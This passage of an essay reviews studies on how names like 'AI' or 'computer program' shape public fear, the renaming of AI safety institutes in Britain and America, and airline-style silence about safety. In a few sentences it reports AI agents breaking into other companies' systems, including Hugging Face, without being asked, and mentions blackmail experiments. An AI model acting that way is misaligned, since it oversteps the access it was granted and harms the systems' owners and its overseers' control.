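Another experiment in the same survey measured attitudes more directly. Respondents said whether they agreed that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed. The term made no clear difference (p = 0.146); if wording had no effect, chance would still produce differences at least this large about one time in seven. This suggests that support for careful management doesn't depend much on the label. About 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots need careful management.

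Answers did change when the question was about a different technology. On a five-point scale, respondents supported developing "high-level machine intelligence" 0.24 points less than developing AI. The survey used the phrase for machines that outperform a typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks, and respondents presumably reacted to that description, not just to the phrase.

### Ten terms for the same system

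In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested the first step of Kaplan's argument more directly. They recruited 397 people, most of them British, through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw one of ten terms for a system, with no description of what the system did, and rated the system on several properties. These included human-likeness, with items such as whether it has intentions, free will and a mind of its own, and controllability, meaning whether humans can control it.

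The table shows how much each term's ratings differed from those for "artificial intelligence" on a five-point scale, adjusted for participants' interest in technology. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Term | Human-likeness | Controllability | Complexity | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | −0.47* | +0.21 | −0.18 | −0.23* |
| Automated system | −0.58* | +0.13 | −0.60* | −0.29* |
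| Computer | −0.75* | +0.71* | −0.53* | +0.23 |
| Computer program | −0.65* | +0.41* | −0.28 | +0.10 |
| Decision support system | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.54* | −0.56* |
| Machine learning | −0.30* | −0.14 | +0.03 | −0.32* |
| Robot | −0.51* | +0.43* | +0.02 | −0.14 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | −0.47* | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.56* |
| Technical system | −0.67* | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.12 |

Kaplan was right that the name brings human qualities to mind. "Artificial intelligence" had the highest human-likeness rating of the ten terms, and eight of the other nine scored significantly lower. Participants associated AI with human traits more than they did a computer. But its average rating was only 2.39, below the midpoint of 3, so on the whole they disagreed that AI has a mind of its own.

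The next step in his argument has less support, because terms that sounded less human did not reliably sound easier to control. "Sophisticated statistical model" and "machine learning" both scored lower than AI on human-likeness but about the same on controllability. "Robot", the word closest to *Westworld*, scored as less human-like and more controllable than AI.

"Computer program" would suit Kaplan best, because participants found it less human-like than AI, more controllable and about as competent. They also rated it 0.87 points more familiar, a large difference that may explain why it did well. A new phrase such as "anthropic computing" would not have that advantage.

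The term made no significant difference when participants judged whether the system would do better than a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Their ratings depended much more on the task, differing by more than 1.8 points on the five-point scale between weather and mental illness. No term differed from "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14.

### A statistical model that judges employees

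In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues had 622 people read about a workplace decision involving an employee called Chris. Some read about a factory, where the decision was which machine parts Chris should check. Others read about a call centre, where Chris's performance was evaluated from the content and tone of his calls. The decision-maker was either a human manager or a system given one of six names, and participants rated the decision for fairness and trust on seven-point scales.

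| Decision-maker | Evaluation: fairness | Evaluation: trust | Assignment: fairness | Assignment: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
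| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |

In the call centre, "sophisticated statistical model" scored about a point higher than "artificial intelligence" on both measures. For trust, that is nearly one standard deviation, a large effect for a change of a few words. In the factory, the same term had the lowest scores. Langer and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the label when they are uneasy about a machine doing the job at all. The job again mattered more than the name. "Artificial intelligence" was rated about two and a half points higher when it assigned Chris's work than when it evaluated him. On a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just, the choice of term made no significant difference.

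The term in the study closest to Chiang's "applied statistics" made the system sound less capable, as he would presumably want, but it also made people more willing to trust it to evaluate an employee. This should worry critics of hype who like his term.

A later pair of experiments also measured what people did. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, first asked 115 people whether they would prefer advice from a human or from a system under various names, for predicting stock prices and for measuring romantic attraction. In the second experiment, 568 people received advice from a system with a randomly assigned name. The researchers then calculated the "weight of advice", which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. Participants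 preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot", and gave more weight to advice from an "algorithm", on both tasks.

People can ignore a chatbot because they think it is bad at predicting stock prices, without being afraid of it, so this isn't clear support for Kaplan, even though "chatbot" suggests a conversation partner and "algorithm" suggests a calculation. Chacon had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an earlier commentary, arguing from a year of posts on X that more human-like names could make people more comfortable with algorithms. He subtracted the share of negative conversations from the share of positive ones and got 42% for "artificial intelligence" and 54% for "machine learning", against 15% for "algorithm" and minus 7% for "machine". The posts are weak evidence for his conclusion because different people use different words. Companies promote their "AI", while users complain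 about "the algorithm" that picks what they see. Still, such a high score for "artificial intelligence" would be surprising if the name itself were so alarming.

### The same articles with and without human-like language

Langer and colleagues tested whether the name makes people think of human qualities. Hou and colleagues tested whether human-like language changes opinions about AI, including the fear of losing control. They kept the word "AI" and rewrote the sentences around it, so their study tested the effect of descriptions of AI, not of the name itself.

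The researchers took published articles about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as Netflix and Amazon, and made two versions of each set. To make the AI seem less human, they replaced verbs that suggest a mind, or described the system as a tool that people use rather than as an actor. For example, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version, and nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. Both versions kept the same facts and neutral attitude to AI.

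Between January and May 2026, participants in the United States with no background in computer science answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. That left 815 people, of whom 718 had read one of the matched texts and 97 had read articles about the dangers of AI.

| Text | Readers | Fear of losing control | Confidence in safety testing | AI's effect on society |
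|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Dangers of AI | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The figures are average changes on five-point scales, and higher numbers in the last column mean a more positive view. The third column shows that agreement with the statements about control fell in every group, but this doesn't show that reading calmed people down, because the statements changed between the two surveys. Participants first judged fairly mild statements, such as that people may come to rely too much on AI for important decisions, and afterwards judged stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off. The groups can still be compared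 with each other, since everyone answered the same questions.

If Kaplan was right about the effect of seeing machines as human, people who read the human-like version should be more afraid of losing control. For language models, the difference was in that direction but only 0.12 points. For recommendation systems, it was half that size and in the opposite direction.

### Reading a Bayes factor

When an ordinary significance test finds no effect, it doesn't show whether the effect is absent or the study was too small to detect it. Hou and colleagues therefore used *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The researchers treated values above 3 as moderate evidence for the favoured hypothesis, values above 10 as strong evidence, and values between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

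For fear of losing control, with both technologies combined, the Bayes factor was 7.14 in favour of no effect, meaning that the data were about seven times as probable if human-like language makes no difference as they were if it does. A reader who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 88% sure that there is no effect. A follower of Kaplan who started out 90% sure that there is one should come down to about 56%, so the experiment should make that person doubtful but would not settle the matter.

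The combined results favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes, including responsibility for harm, the replacement of human workers and AI's overall effect on society. The evidence was inconclusive on the thirteenth, whether AI will match human teachers.

The combined result is less useful for understanding fear of AI than it looks, though, because more than half of these participants had read about recommendation systems, and few people worry about losing control of systems like the one that suggests films on Netflix. For language models alone, the Bayes factor for loss of control was only 1.94 in favour of no effect, which is inconclusive. Someone who started at even odds would end up about 66% sure that there was no effect.

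The result also depends on how large the researchers assumed any effect would be. They assumed a typical size of half a point on a five-point scale. When they halved that, the factor for language models fell to 1.09, which is no evidence either way. Based on a calculation from the published p-value, the true difference for language models could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about a quarter of a point. So human-like wording probably has no large immediate effect on fear of losing control, but a small one remains quite possible.

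The subject of the articles seems to have mattered more than the wording. Agreement with the statements about control fell by about 0.35 points among people who had read about language models and by about 0.72 points among those who had read about recommendation systems. People who have just spent twenty minutes reading about film suggestions probably think of those when asked whether humans could turn an AI off. That fits Zhang and Dafoe's finding that different terms make people think of different machines. A new name might also reduce fear by making people think of something harmless, but it would not change the more dangerous systems.

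### The danger text

Hou and colleagues included the articles about danger to check that a single reading could change people's minds. These articles covered catastrophic risks, the warnings of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Anthropic's blackmail experiments. After reading them, people took a worse view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). The analysis compared the same people before and after reading, with no control group. But readers of the neutral articles moved slightly the other way on both questions, so taking the survey twice is unlikely to explain the changes.

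The same before-and-after analysis was inconclusive on loss of control, with a factor of 1.47 in favour of no change. This is weak evidence, because the second set of statements was harder to agree with than the first. Agreement fell less among readers of the danger articles than in any other group, so the articles may well have raised this fear, with the harder statements hiding the increase.

Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot, before and after reading. Readers of the danger articles used more human-like language the second time. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but the factor they give, 2.671, is below their own threshold for even moderate evidence. If the effect is real, it complicates Kaplan's view that seeing machines as human makes people afraid, because reading about danger may have made people describe a machine in more human terms.

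### One reading and decades of use

None of these experiments could recreate the situation Kaplan had in mind, in which the field had a different name from the start. Everyone who took part had been hearing about "artificial intelligence" for years, and nearly nine in ten of Hou's participants had used a chatbot, so reading "computer program" in a survey for a few minutes does not undo the impressions they already had.

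The effect of a name could grow or fade with repeated exposure. Hou and colleagues point out that a small effect could build up over years of headlines, or matter because so many people see them. But Langer's participants knew almost nothing about the system except its name, and the researchers expected the name to matter less once people learned how a system works and how well it performs. People learn that quickly in ordinary life, so they would soon think of a renamed ChatGPT as they already think of ChatGPT.

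Properly testing whether a new name would make AI less frightening would take months. Researchers could ask volunteers to install software that replaces "artificial intelligence" with another term in everything they read online, then compare their fear of AI with that of a group whose reading stays the same. Even then, the experiment would only measure the effect of changing the name now, among people who remember the old one. Comparing countries whose words for AI sound more or less human would cover a longer period, but those countries differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the name.

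Renaming AI would also need the cooperation of the companies that sell it, and the present name is useful to them. McCarthy's term helped to raise money in 1956 and still does. Langer's participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more capable than a "sophisticated statistical model" by more than half a point, and Langer's paper cites reports that many European firms claimed to use AI when they didn't.

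## What has changed when AI safety was given another name?

AI safety researchers have renamed their field several times, usually to win over other researchers, funders or officials. In 2025 the British and American governments also removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes. The British institute has since kept most of its work and received more money. The American one has lost directors and stopped publishing its test results, but long after it changed its name.

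### From friendly AI to "notkilleveryoneism"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, popularised the term "friendly AI" in the early 2000s to mean a system far more capable than people but still good to them. Some people still prefer this name because they think such a system could be friendly to those weaker than itself, but that nothing with that much power over others is really "safe". But "friendly" also suggests good manners, which makes a catastrophic risk sound quaint.

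The term "AI safety" replaced earlier names around 2015. It was broad enough to include keeping self-driving cars from crashing, so researchers who had no interest in superintelligence could work on it without embarrassment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) took this approach and dealt with accidents that badly designed systems might cause. The broad name attracted researchers, but many of them weren't working on catastrophic risks, and people who were began to call their subject "AI existential safety".

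At about the same time, "alignment" spread as a name for the narrower problem of stopping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals that nobody intended. Companies later used the word for training chatbots to follow instructions, and the narrow meaning faded. Some researchers now say they work on alignment because "safety" sounds extreme to them, though ten years ago "alignment" might have struck them as the more extreme term.

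Around 2017, some people suggested replacing the term "AI risk" with "AI accidents", but the new name did not catch on. They thought "AI risk" made listeners picture superintelligent machines, so that people worried about biased software and people worried about extinction seemed to disagree about everything. "Accidents" would put both worries on one scale, from a car crash through the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 to a superintelligent system with a badly chosen goal. The word also implies that harm doesn't require malice. Critics replied that an accident is a departure from how a machine normally works, whereas the worst danger may come from a system working exactly as designed. Others expected the new word to make people think of robots bumping into things, or to soon pick up the reputation of the old one.

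Yudkowsky and others began using the name "AI notkilleveryoneism" half-jokingly around 2022. Like other narrow names, it keeps its meaning but puts people off. It can't be stretched to cover rude chatbots, but government ministers are unlikely to use it officially. Broad names attract more allies, who then change what the names mean.

### How far "safety" has stretched

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the meaning of "safety" has widened. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the way people gradually apply words about harm to more things. Creep is *horizontal* when people apply a word to a new kind of thing, as they did when they extended "bullying" from children to adults at work. It is *vertical* when they apply the word to milder cases, such as calling unintentional or one-off acts bullying.

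In safety science, the discipline behind engineering standards for cars and industrial equipment, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli argue that people who talk about AI have extended "safety" beyond this to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk, and to less severe harms, such as those to mental wellbeing. They don't judge whether this is progress, because widening the term can draw attention to overlooked harms but can also trivialise the worst ones.

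Their choice of starting point matters. Existential risk is a late addition to safety science, but for many of the people who adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015, it was the reason the field existed, and bias and wellbeing were added later. Each side can truthfully complain that the other has stretched the term, so appealing to its original meaning won't settle who should give it up. It is also a little odd to count extinction as a new kind of harm, since safety engineers have always worried about deaths. The scale of the harm and the speculative nature of the evidence are new.

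The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025) want AI safety to include any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They object to defining the field by catastrophic risk or as a branch of safety engineering, and they would judge research on bias or privacy by the same standards as research on superintelligence. This seems a fair way to divide research money. It is less helpful to a government deciding what one small institute should work on, because the institute will have to leave most harms to others.

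### Andrew Ng's laptop and aeroplane

The computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng objects to the term "AI safety" because he thinks people should call applications of AI unsafe, not the technology itself. Ng (2025), in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, compares AI to a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe until someone uses it. He wants to stop harmful uses such as deepfake pornography and unsafe medical diagnoses, and he thinks "responsible AI" would remind people that responsibility lies with whoever builds or uses an application.

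He allows an exception for things like aeroplanes, which can be dangerous if badly built, even with a skilled and attentive pilot. His argument therefore depends on AI being more like a laptop than an aeroplane. Events since he wrote, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face without being asked to, make this harder to believe.

Companies such as Microsoft had already used "responsible AI" for years to describe their work on fairness and privacy, so the term would have been an awkward choice for governments that wanted to move away from arguments about bias. Ng also hoped the change would bring AI's benefits sooner. He blamed the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, for slowing European AI development with "science-fiction" fears, but gave no evidence of the slowdown.

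### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the change brought the institute into line with what most people would expect it to do. He added that its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. Kyle (2025) gave the same reason in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later. He didn't cite any evidence in the speech or the letter of what the public expected.

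His immediate audience was security officials and allied governments, but he also had businesses in mind, which he said would only use AI if they could trust it. The UK government said in its official announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the revitalised institute would boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake. So reassurance was one of the aims, though a minor one.

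The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It also gained a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Its remit no longer covered bias or free speech. Kyle told the committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, including one that funds technical and social solutions to discrimination.

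Kyle also said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. But a critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was deeply concerned that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias, and feared that it would not address harms it had promised to tackle through the institute. Both accounts could be right if the institute had promised more work on bias than it had done. The AI Now Institute worried instead that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence, where the systems' own weaknesses could threaten national security.

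The most serious objection was that "security" leaves out dangers without a human attacker. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the institute would now cover only harms with a clear perpetrator, such as fraud and cyberattacks. It compared this to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about the pilot. That would have been a large change, but Kyle's speech contradicts it. He said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic.

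The AI Security Institute has prospered since then. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, it received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Its stated mission, which mentions neither "safety" nor "security", is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

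### America's three names

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He gave a political reason for the change, saying that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and that these standards would no longer limit innovators (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The announcement was aimed at industry, which would have the centre as its main point of contact in government.

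The centre's duties changed less than the rhetoric. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same", and MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of its core mission. The centre would still help write voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models. It would also guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

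Under the announcement, the centre was to focus on "demonstrable risks", a limit that could matter more than the name. The examples given were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. Officials could have read the phrase as excluding loss of control in June 2025, but that would be much harder after the hacking incidents of 2026.

The table compares the centre's name changes with other changes there. Its sources are Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Edwards' *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

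| Date | Name | Work, staff and control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Main duties continue |
| April 2026 | No change | White House removes the new director, Collin Burns, after four days |
| May 2026 | No change | New testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; more than 40 evaluations completed to date |
| June 2026 | No change | Administration stops the centre from publishing its assessments of models |
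| By October 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Duties stay the same; White House reportedly plans to bring in three senior officials |

The latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It probably follows from President Trump's order that the government rename AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) reported on that order at NASA in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. The web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, lists almost exactly the same duties as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The most damaging changes, to the leadership and the published work, came between the two renamings.

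The centre's priorities shifted under the name CAISI. A presentation by NIST (2026) in March listed five focus areas, the first of which was to support the spread of AI through the American economy. But Transformer's sources said in July that testing and research were continuing as they had since the Biden years. The centre's bigger problem was its lack of influence. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government took the model offline, with little effect on the decision.

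According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader by November, received $10 million a year (about an eighth of the British institute's budget) and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST announced a new CAISSI document that month on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI. NIST's website also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, so the centre either stopped publishing model reports after that or made exceptions.

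### The summits

The word "safety" disappeared even faster from the names of the international AI summits. The UK held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in November 2023, France the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The audience grew with each change. Bletchley was mostly for governments and AI developers concerned about the most advanced models. In Paris, safety came under "trust in AI", one of five themes, which also included the future of work. India presented its summit as the first in the series for the developing world, and "safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes.

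Also at the Paris summit, the American vice president, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Ng quoted the remark with approval. Here the subject did change along with the name, though safety remained part of the summit series. When Kyle warned in Munich about dangers from the models themselves, he cited the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and kept its title.

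### Have the new names helped?

The best argument for renaming is that it gives safety researchers access to governments. Defence and intelligence officials deal with security every day, and the British institute has worked closely with them. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025, and that the institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister. OpenAI and Anthropic both credit the institute with finding vulnerabilities in recent models, but neither lists any found by the American centre.

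It is hard to know how much of this the new name caused. The institute already had its scientists and its access to companies before the name changed in February 2025, and the extra £120 million followed a summer of hacking incidents that would have alarmed ministers anyway. The American government also dropped "safety" from its centre's name, but that centre remains tiny.

In the United States, the strongest point in favour of the new name is that the centre survived. Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, and a body set up under Biden with "safety" in its name was an obvious target. The Center for AI Policy noted that some people had come to associate the word with preventing emotional harm, a highly partisan issue, and Lutnick associated the old approach with censorship. Renaming the institute may have made it easier for Lutnick to keep it. But the new name did not keep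 the centre out of politics for long. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where he used to work.

"Security" is also less clear than its supporters suggest. It can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or protecting people from AI, and the American centre does both. The distinction behind the British renaming disappears in Chinese, where one word, *ānquán*, covers both safety and security. The group that links these institutes across countries has lost the shared name too. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The new name is accurate, but a newcomer might not realise from it that the members look for dangers.

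Treating AI as a security matter can also justify secrecy. Kyle said in Munich that Britain would share some test results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organisation, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. He thought this framing overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

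The old name has also stayed in use. In November 2026, after two renamings, the Associated Press still put "U.S. Center for AI Safety" in its headline. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Britain's AI minister said he wanted the country to lead the world in "AI safety and security". If journalists and ministers keep saying "safety", most of the public will rarely come across the new names, which then can't do much to change how people feel.

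### An experiment on the names

Nobody appears to have published a poll or experiment that compares "AI safety" with "AI security" or the other official names, so their effect on public fear is unmeasured. The word "security" might reassure people by suggesting protection, or alarm them by suggesting threats.

A simple experiment could test the effect of the name. Researchers could show everyone the same short description of a government institute that checks whether AI models can help with weapons, can hack, or show signs that they might escape control. They would randomly vary the name between participants, calling it the AI Safety Institute, the AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or just "a government institute". Participants would then say how likely they think each danger is, how much they worry about AI, how much they trust the institute and whether they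 would give it more money. The answers would show whether a name that calms people also makes them less willing to fund its work.

The sample would have to be large, because any effect of a few words is probably small. Researchers would need about 1,600 people per name, or 6,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two names at the usual 5% significance level. Half of each group could also read a news report in which the institute finds a dangerous flaw in a new model, since most people will hear of such an institute only when something has gone wrong.

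The researchers could test Kyle's claim about public expectations with a separate group. Before reading any description, each participant would see one of the two names and tick the tasks they expect the institute to do, from testing for biological weapons to checking for bias. If those who saw "AI Security Institute" identified the real tasks more accurately than those who saw "AI Safety Institute", that would be some evidence for the reason Kyle gave for the change. A new name can hardly have calmed people who never knew the old one, so the researchers should also ask whether participants had already heard of the institute.

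## Do assurances of safety calm people or remind them of danger?

Some people think companies and governments would be wiser to keep quiet about safety. In August, Gioino (2026) argued in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that Anthropic's constant talk of safety implies that the whole AI industry is unsafe. She wrote that airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it makes people think of a crash.

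Her account of the airlines is partly wrong, and nobody she cites measured how passengers reacted. In experiments on other subjects, people who read about precautions became slightly more concerned about the danger, which gives her some support. The same literature suggests that a confident assurance does more damage when it later proves wrong.

### What the airlines did

By the 1930s, according to Gioino's summary of research by the historian Richard Popp, airlines followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, since any of these might remind people of a crash. Pan Am broke with this custom in the 1980s, when hijackers and bombers were threatening transatlantic flights, and ran a campaign about its safety and security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Gioino reports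 that Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, said this disaster convinced the whole industry to stop using the word "safe" for good.

Winn's own words, quoted in *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads* (Linshi, 2015), were milder. He said Pan Am had advertised itself as "not only the safest, but also the most secure", and that airlines had since been "really careful how they say what they say". Linshi's history is also hard to reconcile with a taboo dating from the 1930s. He writes that airlines often mentioned safety in the 1920s and 1930s, when they had to persuade people to try an unproven way of travelling, and continued to do so until the late 1980s.

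The Lockerbie bombing probably strengthened an existing taboo against airlines advertising their safety. The best evidence that the taboo is older comes from the following year, when the Holmes Report's *Fear of Flying* (1989) quoted Bill Jackman, who handled public information for the American airlines' trade association. He said it was "not unheard of" for an airline to talk about safety on its own, "but historically it is unusual". He would have been unlikely to say this if airlines had advertised safety for sixty years and stopped only after the bombing.

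According to its abstract, Popp's *Commercial pacification* is about how advertisers tried to calm people who were afraid to fly. They saw this fear as feminine and as a symptom of an underdeveloped psyche, and designed campaigns to overcome it. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Rick Popp on Airline Advertising, Fear of Flight* describes these attempts as subtle and sometimes not so subtle. So the airlines avoided pictures that suggested a crash, but they did not ignore the fear. Popp's article stops in the 1970s, so it doesn't cover Lockerbie.

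Some airlines later advertised safety again. USAir did so after fatal crashes at Charlotte and Pittsburgh in the 1990s, and Business Travel News' *USAir Sidebar* said this broke an old industry taboo. Kiwi International, a discount airline, boasted of its "perfect safety record" after a crash at its competitor ValuJet. A few years later, regulators shut Kiwi down for safety violations, according to the blog Fly the Branded Skies.

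A Salon columnist (2005) described the custom more exactly, writing that an airline may call itself safe but not safer than the others. This version supports Gioino's case against Anthropic, whose emphasis on safety, she notes, has persuaded corporate customers that its models are less risky than its competitors' models. Such a claim may win customers for one company while making the public more suspicious of every company in the industry, and airlines had good reason to avoid it.

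The Holmes Report gave two reasons for the airlines' silence about safety. Passengers who keep hearing how safe an airline is may start to wonder why it needs to convince them, and a crash destroys the credibility of an airline that has spent millions of dollars promising safety. Gioino argues that assurances remind people of danger, but Pan Am's experience fits the second reason at least as well, because the campaign might have calmed passengers until the day of the bombing.

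Airlines' silence about safety did not keep passengers calm. In a 1989 poll by the research firm Yankelovich Clancy Shulman, 64% of Americans said flying was less safe than it had been five years earlier, and 20% said it was safer. They most often blamed ageing aircraft and poor maintenance, problems that few airlines would have mentioned in advertisements. People kept flying, much as many people who are wary of AI keep using it.

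### Anthropic's advertisement

Gioino's main example is an Anthropic television advertisement called "There's hope in hard questions". It opens on a burning house, then shows facial-recognition software scanning a crowd, a person sleeping on a city street, and rows of tombstones. A voice asks questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Sam Altman of OpenAI said that when he first saw it, "i thought this was satire".

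According to Gioino, ordinary viewers came away thinking that all AI companies, including Anthropic, were bringing about a dystopian future. She may be right, but she cites no survey of viewers. Altman's reaction can't replace one, because he runs Anthropic's main competitor and had already accused it of marketing through fear. Kahn reported that Amodei himself does not expect a marketing campaign to win back the public's trust.

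The advertisement is also a poor test of the airline argument. Pan Am told passengers that they were safe, whereas Anthropic asked whether people could trust AI and showed them a cemetery. Gioino appeals to the linguist George Lakoff, who pointed out that people told not to think of an elephant have to picture one first. That could explain why the sentence "our planes don't crash" might frighten someone, but it isn't needed to explain why a burning house would. If the advertisement did make viewers gloomier, the most likely cause is its gloomy pictures, so a company would learn little from it about whether to use the word "safety". Anthropic could check whether the pictures were the cause by showing some people the same voiceover with neutral ones.

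### Other people spoke for the airlines

The main objection to the comparison is that airlines could keep quiet about safety because others were talking about it. Jackman's association spent much of its effort publicising government statistics on flight safety, and he said this third-party endorsement added credibility. Al Becker of American Airlines described his company's policy as "you do it; you don't talk about it", though its advertisements did praise the skill of its pilots and mechanics. At El Al, the Israeli airline, passengers could see the security guards and had to arrive two hours early for checks.

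Accident investigators also mattered. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates every US civil aviation accident. It can't impose rules, but more than 80% of its recommendations have led to some change, according to the New York City Bar Association's *Report on Aviation Safety*. At the fatal accident rate the agency reported for US airlines in 1996, a passenger could expect to fly day and night for more than 438 years before being in a fatal accident.

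Air travel has become far safer. Ask the Pilot's *Counting Up, Counting Down* lists 27 major accidents in 1985, which killed almost 2,500 people. In the United States, no commercial airliner had a fatal crash between 2009 and January 2025, according to MSU Denver's *Fear is flying high*. People then became nervous again after a series of widely reported accidents, even though flying was still one of the safest ways to travel.

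This objection is weaker if Popp's unwritten rules do go back to the 1930s, because that would mean airlines avoided the subject of safety long before they had such a good record. But according to the abstract of Popp's article, many consumers still had deep concerns about air safety during the decades it covers, so neither the silence nor the soothing advertisements had removed the fear.

AI companies have much less outside support. No US agency has a comparable duty to investigate every serious AI incident, and the country's testing centre had stopped publishing its model assessments by the summer of 2026. If AI companies stopped mentioning safety now, people would still hear about the subject from critics and reports of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems.

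Outside support can also fail to reassure. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airline executives asked lawmakers to put a federal agency in charge of airport security, and some observers expected the airlines to mention this in their advertising. Kevin Mitchell of the Business Travel Coalition, which represented corporate travellers, doubted that federal officers alone would restore confidence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Airlines Cautious in Return to Ads* (2001), he complained that one television channel showed the transportation secretary saying the system was safe while another showed the president's plane flying with fighter jets beside it. Viewers could reasonably have trusted the sight of the fighters more than the secretary's statement.

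### Precautions as a sign of danger

Researchers have tested this kind of inference with mobile phones. Phones and their masts give off radio waves, and most health authorities see no convincing evidence that these harm people. Some recommend precautions anyway, in case later research finds a danger. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) describes two opposite ways people might react to these measures. They might trust the authorities more and feel safer, or they might conclude that the risk is real.

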